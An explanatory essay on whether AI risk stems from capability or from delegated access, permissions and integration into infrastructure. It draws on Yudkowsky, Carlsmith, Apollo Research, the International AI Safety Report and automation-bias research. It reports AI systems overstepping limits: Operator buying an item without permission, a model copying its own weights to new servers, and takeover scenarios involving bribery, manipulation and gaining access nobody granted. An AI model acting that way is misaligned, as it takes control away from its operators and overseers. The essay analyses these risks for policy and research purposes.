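# Delegated authority and infrastructure integration as what makes an AI system critical

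## The claim that danger depends on what AI systems are put in charge of

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about where the danger comes from. Many say it comes from capability, meaning what a system can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. They think AI becomes dangerous once somebody builds a sufficiently able system. Others say it comes from delegation, meaning letting a system decide or act on someone's behalf, whether by explicit grant or by habit. They think the danger grows as banks, power grids, armies and the AI companies themselves come to rely on AI to operate. Which view is right affects whether governments should mostly watch the next model or what people connect the models to.

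### Models, agents and tool calls

A model is the trained core of a modern AI system. Developers produce it by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program returns useful outputs. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in ordinary software and specify which tools the model can use, such as web search or a payment service, and how its output should be formatted to request them. When the model's output contains such a request, called a tool call, the software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces the next step. An AI agent is a model running in this loop to work through a task over many steps.

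An agent's reach depends on how well it plans and writes, which is largely determined by the model, and on its operational access. Operational access means the connections, credentials and tools through which the agent can act, whether or not that access was intended. It differs from permission, which is what the system's operators have authorised the agent to do with that access.

An AI system can have enough access to take an action without having permission to take it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a small case. A user told Operator, an agent made by OpenAI, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator had the access it needed to buy the item and did so without permission, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible.

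An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This differs from a malfunction, such as misreading a gauge, because a misaligned system may read every gauge correctly and use the readings for a purpose nobody gave it.

### The first critical try

The more familiar picture of AI danger centres on misalignment at the moment a system first becomes dangerously intelligent. Its best-known statement is *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking.) Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but Yudkowsky argues that they cannot do so at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level kills everyone. People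 can learn a good deal beforehand from weaker systems, but alignment has to be right on what he calls the "first critical try". He thinks most of the lethality comes from having no second try, and grants that with unlimited retries people would solve the problem in a hundred years.

On the standard reading, which Carlsmith (2024) gives in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the first critical try is the first occasion on which an AI has a decisive strategic advantage. This is a position from which one AI system, or a set of them, could disempower humanity if it tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of such advantage, according to whether one system could succeed alone or several would have to act. Until the first critical try, people are safe because the AI could not take over, but from then on they rely on its motives to keep it from trying.

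Carlsmith also points out that critical tries can be ordinary. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if it would be disastrous for the assumption to be false. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, and people do it without worry. People can also succeed on the first attempt. They landed on the moon after practising on lower-stakes problems that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The worry about AI therefore depends on a further claim that practice on weaker systems will not teach enough.

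Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defend that claim in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage that a commenter reproduced beneath Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In their analogy, you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you test him first as mock dictator of your town. He behaves well, but you learn little from this, because the townspeople were watching and could still have beaten him up, and he never had an army to command. An AI that cannot take over is in the same position as Bob in the town. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the same material, they add that their concern holds whether progress is fast or slow, because the first systems powerful enough to be a point of no return will still differ in critical ways from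 any system that was safe to study.

Carlsmith notes that a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be a succession of systems, each more likely to succeed than the last, rather than one particular system that gets the advantage.

### The rival argument

The rival view is that AI systems become critical as people put them in charge of things. A critical system is one whose failure, misuse or withdrawal would cause severe harm before people could stop or replace it. This definition doesn't refer to intelligence, so a fairly ordinary model that dispatches all of a city's ambulances could meet it, while a brilliant one confined to answering chess questions might not.

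The materials for this picture come from several authors, who do not all accept the whole of it. Put in order, they make an argument with five premises:

1. The harm a system can do depends on its access, its permissions and the importance of what it touches, as well as on its capability.
2. People hand over most of that power; systems do not take it.
3. People hand it over in many steps, each attractive at the time.
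4. People cannot undo some of the accumulated steps in time.
5. Disaster then no longer requires misalignment.

On this view, AI reaches the critical point through a series of choices by firms, states and users to delegate to it, not through a property of one model.

Premise 1 is fairly uncontroversial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, the likelihood and severity of losing control of AI depend heavily on where and how people deploy it, even when the systems have worrying capabilities and tendencies. Stix and colleagues identify three high-stakes settings, which are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They include AI research because systems that speed up the development of better systems might cause an abrupt rise in capability. They claim that a malfunction in these settings is likely to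 do more damage, not that it is more likely to happen.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 2. In one of Yudkowsky's examples of a first critical try, someone has explicitly authorised the system to build nanotechnology. In others, the system gets onto the internet without authorisation, or pays or manipulates a person to do what it cannot do itself. He therefore sees delegation as one route to catastrophe, but not a necessary one. Carlsmith describes another way power could change hands. Where AI agents are widely integrated into economic and military functions, an increasing share of power may come to run "via" them, since a defender against an AI hacker may need AI for cybersecurity and a state facing an army run with AI may want one of its own. No one loses power by force in this scenario, though it is less clear how freely they give it up.

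The word "most" in premise 2 also matters, because it allows the premise to be true when the conclusion is false. Suppose people hand over nine-tenths of the power that AI systems ever hold, but some system can take the remaining tenth by itself, and that tenth is enough to make it dangerous.

Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, illustrates the piecemeal character of the process (premise 3) by borrowing the figure of Bob and imagining his career. Today's Bobs are coding and personal assistants that do short, well-defined tasks. Later Bobs will do the work of an intern, then of a junior and a more senior employee, and then manage teams of other Bobs. Perhaps one will eventually run a town and another a province. Each promotion follows a record of good work. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to give systems broader access and permissions, and the *International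 AI Safety Report 2026* notes the pressure on companies to skimp on safeguards, such as limits on access, when these are costly or slow to develop. Stix and colleagues write that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which it may be hard to identify the moment when people lost control.

Delegated power is critical only if people cannot always take it back, and Premise 4 holds that they cannot. The premise depends on recoverability, which is whether people can notice a failure, withdraw the delegation and restore the function before the harm becomes permanent. Where recovery is possible, a firm that has trusted an agent with too much can revoke its passwords and hire staff. Carlsmith quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a point after which society "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". In Christiano's scenario, a war, a cyberattack or some other shock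 causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures worsen the shock, which pushes more systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, describe a slower process with a similar outcome.

Premise 5 differs most from the usual account. Stix and colleagues use the term "state of vulnerability" for a condition in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access, permission and capability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. They compare it to sitting on a powder keg. The spark could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", an error with no unintended aim behind it, so solving alignment would not remove the vulnerability. They reach this view by mapping hypothetical futures and don't estimate how likely any of them is, so they offer a structural argument but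 not yet a measured risk.

The conclusion does not depend equally on all five premises. Without premise 5, delegation could still determine when misalignment becomes fatal, but the argument would no longer support the warning that an aligned system can also cause disaster. The conclusion depends more on premise 2. If a sufficiently capable system can obtain whatever access it lacks, the critical point is once again a property of the model, and people's choices about delegation affect little more than the timing.

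### A strong and a weak version

The claim that danger depends on what AI systems are put in charge of is often used to mean two different things. In the strong version, a model that nobody has put in charge of anything cannot do serious damage, however capable it is. In the weak version, delegation contributes to harm in combination with capability and some failure or misuse.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor lean towards the strong version. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep AI under control without first aligning it, and that this does not look especially hard. They say these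 limits "are (and should be)" external, which makes the claim partly a recommendation. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly redesigns AI.

Although Narayanan and Kapoor locate the danger in deployment, they doubt that people are handing over authority carelessly. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, against 11 per cent the year before, though a figure from 2024 is weak evidence about 2026. They also point to malpractice liability and professional codes as restraints. In line with this view, their policy advice in a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is to spread defences across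 society instead of trying to stop AI's spread at a single chokepoint. The essay acknowledges that many readers accept the economic half of their view but remain unconvinced by the half about safety.

Yudkowsky rejects the strong version. In *AGI Ruin* he claims that a sufficiently powerful system could bootstrap itself to overwhelming capabilities "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". His example is a system with internet access that emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and persuades or bribes someone to mix the proteins that come back. He also suggests that a system much smarter than people would probably need no channel beyond producing outputs that they look at. If so, the only delegation required is switching the system on and reading what it writes. But the argument is about systems with "sufficiently high" powers, and how high that is has yet to be shown.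 According to a review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

More writers hold the weak version. Stix and colleagues do, since their state of vulnerability requires capability as well as access and permission, and they allow that future systems might persuade people to grant more access and permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar position. So does Barak, who grants that once models are deeply integrated into infrastructure, all of them turning malicious at once could cause damage as severe as extinction. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what would happen before that. He expects increasingly large failures first, so people will have had "many shots and missed them all" if they end in catastrophe.

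The weak version can be too easy to accept, since hardly anyone denies that it matters what an AI system is connected to. The claim becomes substantial when it specifies whether restricting delegation, with capability held fixed, would remove most of the danger or only a little of it. Even then, there is still a critical try. Bob became dangerous when somebody put him in charge of the country, and the trial in the town could not reproduce that. A company or ministry that gives an AI system control it cannot take back is in much the same position, and may be in it several times, with a different system and a different untested assumption each time.

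## Capability, access, permission and the importance of what a system controls

Premise 1 is that four things determine how much harm an AI system can do: its capability, its access, its permissions and the importance of what it controls. Stating them separately is useful only if they don't always increase together. If more capable systems always had more access to more important things, we could judge how much harm a system can do from its capability alone.

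### Changing one factor at a time

An electricity company might use a language model to answer its engineers' questions about the grid. Replacing the model with a better one, and changing nothing else, increases only its capability. The company could instead keep the old model and give it access to the software that opens and closes circuit breakers. If an engineer has to approve each switching operation, removing that rule widens the model's permissions. The importance of what the model controls can also vary while its capability, access and permissions stay the same, because a breaker may supply a car park or a hospital.

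Operator, the shopping agent, had the access it needed to buy an item but not the permission. A system can also have permission without access. In an example from Stix and colleagues, a system is permitted to publish posts on a social media site but has no connection to the site, so the permission has no effect until somebody connects the system.

The word "permission" also covers two different arrangements. A company can instruct a model not to pay any bill above $500, which works as long as the model follows the instruction. Or it can have its bank reject larger payments, whatever the model outputs. Training alone did not stop Operator's purchase. A limit that other software enforces is a limit on access, and it is more dependable than an instruction.

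Authors use the word "capability" in incompatible ways. Stix and colleagues mean what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. By that definition, a model can have the capability to run a payments department even if it is on a laptop with no internet connection. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, uses the word for the actions an agent can carry out with the tools and resources it has. Its claim that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier" is closer to a restatement of premise 1 than a rejection of it, since an agent gains a capability in this sense whenever somebody connects it to a new tool. Only Stix and colleagues' definition allows capability to stay fixed while access changes.

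### Two frameworks with one source

Stix and colleagues build their framework on deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context combines what a system is for with where it works. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive and one that helps select targets are both in a military environment, but only the targeting system is in what they call a high-stakes context. In such a context, malfunctions could cause severe harm, and the setting is complex and leaves little time to respond, so one failure can set off others. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, which is roughly what operational access means. Permissions authorise the system to use its capabilities through those affordances.

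They advise asking whether the task needs each affordance and considering every action the affordance would make possible, including those nobody has in mind. Permissions should be the minimum the task requires, a rule computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names criticality, access and permissions as the factors in a system's surroundings that bear on loss of control. Criticality is the importance of the systems or processes with which the AI interacts, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing. Access and permissions correspond closely to what Stix and colleagues call affordances and permissions. Criticality is narrower than deployment context because it covers only how much depends on those systems or processes, not the AI's own job.

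Bengio and colleagues cite the Apollo report as their source for the three factors, and Charlotte Stix is a member of their writing group, so the two groups did not reach the same conclusion independently. A large panel of experts thought the proposal worth adopting, which is some evidence in its favor.

The accounts differ on what else loss of control requires. Bengio and colleagues say the system must also have sufficient capability and a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use that capability against people's intentions. Stix and colleagues think an ordinary malfunction could be enough.

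Apollo's researchers chose factors outside the model because, they say, policymakers could not yet use a framework based on capabilities and propensities, although it would be "intuitive and ideal". Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need to cause loss of control, including whether it would need to be able to copy itself. They have not agreed on thresholds either. When Stix and colleagues wrote, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much AI had already sped up AI development. There is also no accepted way to add up several moderate capabilities that might be dangerous together. A company can find out which passwords it has given an agent much more easily than it can determine whether the agent's capabilities are dangerous.

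So the choice is based on what people can observe and change today. It doesn't imply that access and permissions matter more than capability, and the framework is not evidence for the strong version of the delegation argument.

### What "critical" means in law

Stix and colleagues use the American legal definition to support their choice of infrastructure as a high-stakes setting. In *Critical infrastructures protection*, a 2001 section of the U.S. Code, Congress defined critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or public health or safety.

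The legal definition of critical infrastructure differs from the idea of a critical AI system. The legal label applies to the power station, and an AI system that plans the station's canteen menus is not critical just because it is used there. Congress considered only what would happen if the asset stopped working, but an AI system can do great damage while working perfectly for the wrong person. The legal definition also doesn't consider how long a replacement would take, though a system that people can replace in five minutes is hardly critical in the sense that matters for AI.

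The European Union's directive on the resilience of critical entities includes in its definition of critical infrastructure any part of a system that is necessary for providing an essential service. If a grid operator could no longer supply power without a particular AI system, that AI system might itself qualify as critical infrastructure.

Congress also wanted disruptions to infrastructure to be rare, brief, geographically limited and manageable. Much the same criteria apply to errors by an AI system, and they can be roughly quantified.

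### Expected loss before stopping

Suppose a system makes occasional errors and carries on until somebody stops it. On average, the loss by then is:

Expected loss = error rate × actions per unit of time × time to stop × loss per error

The error rate depends mostly on the model and the difficulty of the task. The other three terms depend on where people put the model and how they supervise it. Time to stop includes the time it takes to notice a problem and act on it.

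Now take one model that errs once in 10,000 actions and give it three different jobs.

| Job | Actions before anyone can stop it | Expected errors | Loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that a person checks before sending | None that take effect | Near zero | Small | Near zero |
| Paying 1,000 invoices a day, with a daily check | 1,000 | 0.1 | Up to $500 | At most $50 |
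| Taking 1,000 actions a minute, where stopping takes 45 minutes | 45,000 | 4.5 | $1 million | $4.5 million |

The expected loss in the last job is 90,000 times that in the invoice job, although the model is the same, because the system takes 45 times as many actions before anyone can stop it and each error costs 2,000 times as much. To reduce the expected loss to $50 by improving the model alone, its developers would have to lower the error rate to about one in 900 million. Stopping the system within 45 seconds would reduce the expected loss to $75,000 with no change to the model.

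The numbers are invented, but people who study AI deployments worry about the same factors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists among its hazardous conditions a system that operates faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene, monitoring data filtered only by automated components before a person sees it, and dependencies that prevent people from safely shutting the system down or undoing its work. All of these lengthen the time it takes to stop the system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy AI agents, concludes that the same type of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, and that an organisation may reasonably accept a higher failure rate where the harm is minor.

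### Deriving permissions from mistakes

*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a procedure for applying Apollo's framework to decide which affordances and permissions a defence or intelligence agency should restrict first. The agency tests the system on questions that resemble its real work and identifies the affordances and permissions the system would need to act on its wrong answers. The agency then restricts those that a wrong answer requires and the right answer does not.

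Pistillo and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that handles classified records. An analyst with a "secret" clearance asks it to summarize 11 pages of handwritten notes from a "top secret" briefing, in which some lines have classification marks and others have none. In the wrong answers, the assistant marks every unmarked line top secret without telling the analyst, marks them all unclassified in the same way, or includes their content in the summary without a mark. In the right answer, it leaves those lines out, suggests marks for them and tells the analyst that a person must review the suggestions. Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the wrong answers would plausibly need, and withdraw the permissions to edit the suggested marks into the notes and to write summaries that draw on unmarked lines. The assistant can still give the right answer without these two. In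 terms of the formula, withdrawing them makes the model's errors less harmful without changing its error rate.

Pistillo and colleagues make a proposal but report no results from any model. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, so the paper is not an independent check on the framework either. They acknowledge that benchmarks can be unrealistic and incomplete, and that a system may recognise when it is being tested. They also assume that the agency can enforce the limits, which looks difficult even in their own example because the assistant has to read the unmarked lines to suggest marks for them. Unless the agency has one process read those lines and another write the summary, the rule against using the lines is only an instruction to the model.

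### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, which doesn't show whether errors are correlated. Suppose the invoice system gets everything right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 and gets every invoice wrong on the remaining day, perhaps because a software update has scrambled the account numbers. Its error rate is still one in 10,000 and its expected loss is still at most $50 a day, but the firm could now lose up to $500,000 in one day, which could bankrupt a small firm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that failures may also become correlated across essential institutions if these depend on the same models. A thousand firms might then suffer such losses on the same day, and the total could be far more than a thousand times one firm's loss if each was relying on the others to recover.

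Deliberate action is a worse problem for the formula. Accidental errors can affect any action, but a misaligned system, or an attacker who controls one, can choose the most damaging action and take it when nobody is watching. An error rate measured in testing is a poor guide to that risk. The maximum loss before anyone steps in is a more useful figure. It is $500,000 for the invoice system and, in theory, $45 billion for the fast one. The $500 limit on each invoice keeps the maximum loss down whether the cause is accidental or deliberate, provided that the system cannot change the limit.

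The formula also counts capability only as reliability, so a more capable model always appears safer. But people who fear capable systems worry that such a system can do more with the same access. A weak model with an email account can send embarrassing messages, while a strong one might persuade an employee to reveal a password. The formula also ignores the harm that withdrawing a system can cause.

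Sienicki and Sienicki argue that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one universal equation would obscure the differences between routes to catastrophe. People can cause severe harm, for instance, by misusing a system with little autonomy. They are right, so the formula above should be read as describing only accidental errors in one deployment, where it supports premise 1 quite strongly.

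### When the factors are not independent

The electricity company could change one factor at a time because it was making the changes, but a sufficiently capable system might make some of them itself. This is the main objection to treating the factors as separate, and Stix and colleagues accept much of it. They think future systems may get round limits on access and permission in ways nobody can currently foresee. Some kinds of access also allow a system to gain more access. For example, a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can assign itself computing power or raise its own privileges. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe the dangerous environment as one in which systems "have or can gain" access. They cite a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers.

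A more capable model can also lead the people in charge to raise the other factors. Suppose the firm with the invoice system buys a model that makes one-tenth as many errors. Impressed by its record, the firm raises the limit to $5,000 an invoice and checks the payments every seven working days instead of daily. The expected loss between checks rises from $50 to $350, despite the lower error rate.

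These two kinds of dependence have opposite implications. If a firm delegates more to a model because the model is better, the danger still comes from the decision to delegate, as the argument claims. But the danger comes from the system's capability when it obtains access that nobody meant it to have, and restricting delegation then helps only while the restrictions hold.

Apollo's idea of a state of vulnerability concerns AI systems that could cause loss of control. Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for outcomes ranging from great damage that people can contain only with difficulty to permanent catastrophes such as extinction. Society might enter a state of vulnerability because people give an advanced system broad affordances and permissions in a high-stakes setting, whether through mistaken assumptions, a wish for more functionality or pressure from competitors. It might also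 enter one because a system exploits a weakness to obtain resources that nobody intended it to have.

Stix and colleagues also claim that most paths out of a state of vulnerability end in loss of control, because a system is unlikely to work for its whole service life without any malfunction. But most malfunctions are harmless, even in important places, and the claim holds only if one is severe enough to make use of the system's access. They fill this gap with the precautionary principle, reasoning that society should assume such a system is unsafe because nobody could prove it safe in advance. That may be a sensible rule for planning, but it doesn't show that loss of control is probable.

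The definition is more useful than the forecast. Under it, access includes whatever a system could reach from where it already is, and premise 1 needs the same amendment. A firm can list the credentials it has issued to an agent without knowing anything about the model, but it needs to know how capable the model is to work out what the agent could obtain with them.

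## Formal authority, dependence and operational access as three routes to a critical position

An AI system can come to hold a critical position in three separate ways. It may have formal authority, which is a recognised right to decide, given by law, contract or an organisation's rules. People may depend on it in practice, so that they keep the right to decide but can no longer do without its output. Or it may have operational access, whether or not anyone intended it to. A firm therefore can't tell from a list of the system's credentials whether anybody would overrule the system, or whether work could continue without it.

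A tax office might use a program to assess returns. If the rules make the program's assessment binding unless the taxpayer appeals, the program has formal authority. If an officer has to sign every assessment but the office cannot get through its caseload without the program, the office depends on it. If the program uses the same login as the refunds department, it has operational access to refunds, even though nobody decided that it should pay them.

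| | Formal authority | De facto dependence | Operational access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it? | A legislature, a board or a contracting party | Nobody in particular; users do, by habit | Whoever connects the system or issues its credentials, sometimes by mistake |
| How does it grow? | By new rules or contracts | With use, as alternatives fall away | With each new connection or shared login |
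| How do people notice it? | They read the rules | They try to work without the system | They audit credentials and logs, or suffer an incident |
| How do people withdraw it? | They change the rules | They build an alternative first | They revoke the credentials, if they know them all |

### A minister without a minister's powers

Albania's AI "minister" looks like the clearest grant of formal authority to software anywhere. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant that helped citizens get documents from the state's online portal. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to it step by step.

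The decree that accompanied the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The title of minister therefore did not give Diella a right to award contracts, and Rama, a politician whom parliament could remove, remained answerable for the system.

Whether an AI system has an official title is poor evidence of whether it controls decisions. If officials sign whatever ranking of bids Diella produces, the software determines who wins, and it would do so without the title. A scoring tool with no title in another ministry could have the same influence. To find out what such a system decides, an investigator would need to know how often officials reject its rankings and what happens to officials who do.

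### How an adviser gains control without gaining the right

Economists studied this gap between rights and control long before language models. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal, such as a chief executive, and a subordinate who advises her. They must choose one project, or none, from several that look identical at the start. The model has four steps:

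1. The principal settles who will have the right to choose.
2. Each of them makes an effort to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the adviser with probability *e*.
3. Whoever lacks the right to choose tells the other as much as he or she wishes.
4. Whoever has the right chooses.

Suppose the principal keeps the right. Her best project is worth *B* to her. The adviser has his own favourite, perhaps because it would help his career, and on average it is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. If she has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her best one and gets *B*. If she hasn't but the adviser has, she could choose blindly, but at least one of the projects would be very bad for her. She does better to approve his proposal. If neither of them knows anything, they do nothing.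 Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can therefore expect:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α*B*

The second term covers the cases where the adviser has real authority. These cases occur with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, and in all of them the principal could still legally overrule him.

The same expression also determines how much checking is worthwhile for her. If she learns the answer herself, she gains *B* but gives up the *e*α*B* she could have expected from relying on the adviser. The benefit of checking is therefore (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or his interests come closer to hers.

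An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose α is 0.8 and the cost of the principal's effort is half of *E*² times *B*. Her best choice of *E* is then 1 − 0.8*e*. If her adviser knows the answer half the time, she informs herself in 60 per cent of cases and he has real authority in 20 per cent. If he is replaced by one who knows the answer 90 per cent of the time, she informs herself in only 28 per cent of cases and the new adviser has real authority in about 65 per cent. Her expected payoff, after the cost of her effort, rises from 0.58*B* to 0.76*B*, so losing most of her control does not seem careless.

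This supports premise 3 of the delegation argument, that people hand over power in steps that are each attractive at the time. It also explains why a rule that "a human must approve" can give the human so little control. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority, because they leave the superior less time to investigate, and an AI system that produces hundreds of proposals an hour creates both. The EU's highest court addressed a similar gap between formal and real authority when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

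Reviewing the system's work after it has acted doesn't close the gap either. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the principal can reverse his decision later, at some loss to herself. She does so only when leaving the decision in place would cause her a greater loss, so mistakes that would cause a smaller loss stand.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI imperfectly. Half of their argument is about motivation. An adviser works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, which is a reason to give authority to people but not to software. The boss in their model also knows how closely the adviser's interests match her own. Someone using an AI system has to estimate this, usually from its record, and if its worst errors are hard to see, she will overestimate the match and check too little.

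A right to approve can be useful even to somebody who knows nothing about the projects. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which the adviser's information can be verified and one of the plausible projects would lose money. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the adviser shows that his proposal is not that project. An approval rule for AI should likewise work better if the system has to supply evidence that a reviewer can check quickly, such as the contract clause its recommendation is based on.

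### How often people follow wrong advice

Aghion and Tirole's principal defers when it pays her to. Experiments suggest that people also defer when it doesn't.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the experimenters had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others falsely. In the first of three experiments, participants with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when its answers were correct, and 15 points lower when they were false. Those who consulted it followed its false answers about four times in five. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it. However, the puzzles were short and little was at stake,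 so people may be more careful with decisions such as loans.

Professionals doing their own work are a harder test of whether people defer to AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. All of the radiologists had the image and the training to read it, so they did not accept wrong suggestions for lack of information.

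The tendency to rely too much on automated aids is much older than chatbots. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students flew a simulated aircraft with accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that alerted them to events on those instruments. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events.

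Rates of deference vary with the task, and a sample of 27 radiologists is small. But the studies all show that a person who is present, informed and entitled to disagree often defers to the machine anyway. They measure real authority rather than dependence, because every participant could have done the task without the machine.

### Power as the other side's dependence

Dependence begins when going without something is no longer realistic. The sociologist Richard Emerson's definition of dependence works well for suppliers and software. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of a relationship rather than a person, so "X has power" is empty until we specify over whom. His central claim is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants something that A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get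 it elsewhere, taking into account the expense and difficulty of the alternatives.

Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. A hospital might depend on a software company for ten years without anyone noticing the company's power, because the company never asked for anything the hospital minded giving.

Emerson lists four changes that would make such a relationship more equal. The hospital could come to want the product less, or it could find other suppliers. The company could come to value the hospital more, perhaps for the prestige of having it as a customer. Or the hospitals could negotiate together, so that the company can't turn to another hospital. He distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the other's demands is less painful. For example,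 a hospital might come to care less about checking the software's work, which would ease its discomfort but leave it just as dependent on the company.

Emerson's theory is about people and groups. When an organisation depends on a program with no aims of its own, the resulting power belongs to whoever controls the program, normally the supplier and occasionally an intruder. A misaligned AI system is the exception, because it could have its own aims and use that power to advance them. Dependence can be dangerous even when nobody exploits it, because the system may stop working.

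### Three outages in November 2026

Within five days in November 2026, faults disrupted Microsoft's office services, American air traffic control and JPMorgan Chase, and the timing led some people to suspect AI. The US homeland security secretary told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though he also called the incidents individually unrelated, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The evidence so far points to ordinary faults. Microsoft said that its outage had nothing to do with AI agents, and the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The incidents are useful here because the equipment that disrupted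 these services had no authority over anybody.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that the outage began in its gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and services such as email. In July, engineers deployed a fix containing a defect that caused no problems for more than three months. On 12 November, a routine switch moved traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meetings service, onto the gateway that also carried email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. The extra load triggered the defect and servers stopped responding. The system sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed in the same way. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive.

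Microsoft email was down for almost 24 hours. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations, and staff went back to paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Courts in Singapore and the Philippines had trouble too. Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers that came back, and they failed again. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change were also little help, because this change was months old. The connectors that let Anthropic's and OpenAI's models read Microsoft email returned errors.

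The following day the FAA halted departures across the United States for more than four hours. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through a router installation without knowing the fibre-optic line was faulty. This flooded the network with signals, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, and the problem affected both primary and backup lines.

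The companies involved dispute parts of this account. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new type, believes its device worked as the installer had configured it. The transportation secretary has since asked for an independent investigation, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), so the explanation may change. Whoever is right, the FAA, not the router, had the authority to ground flights, and it did so because its controllers could no longer rely on their equipment.

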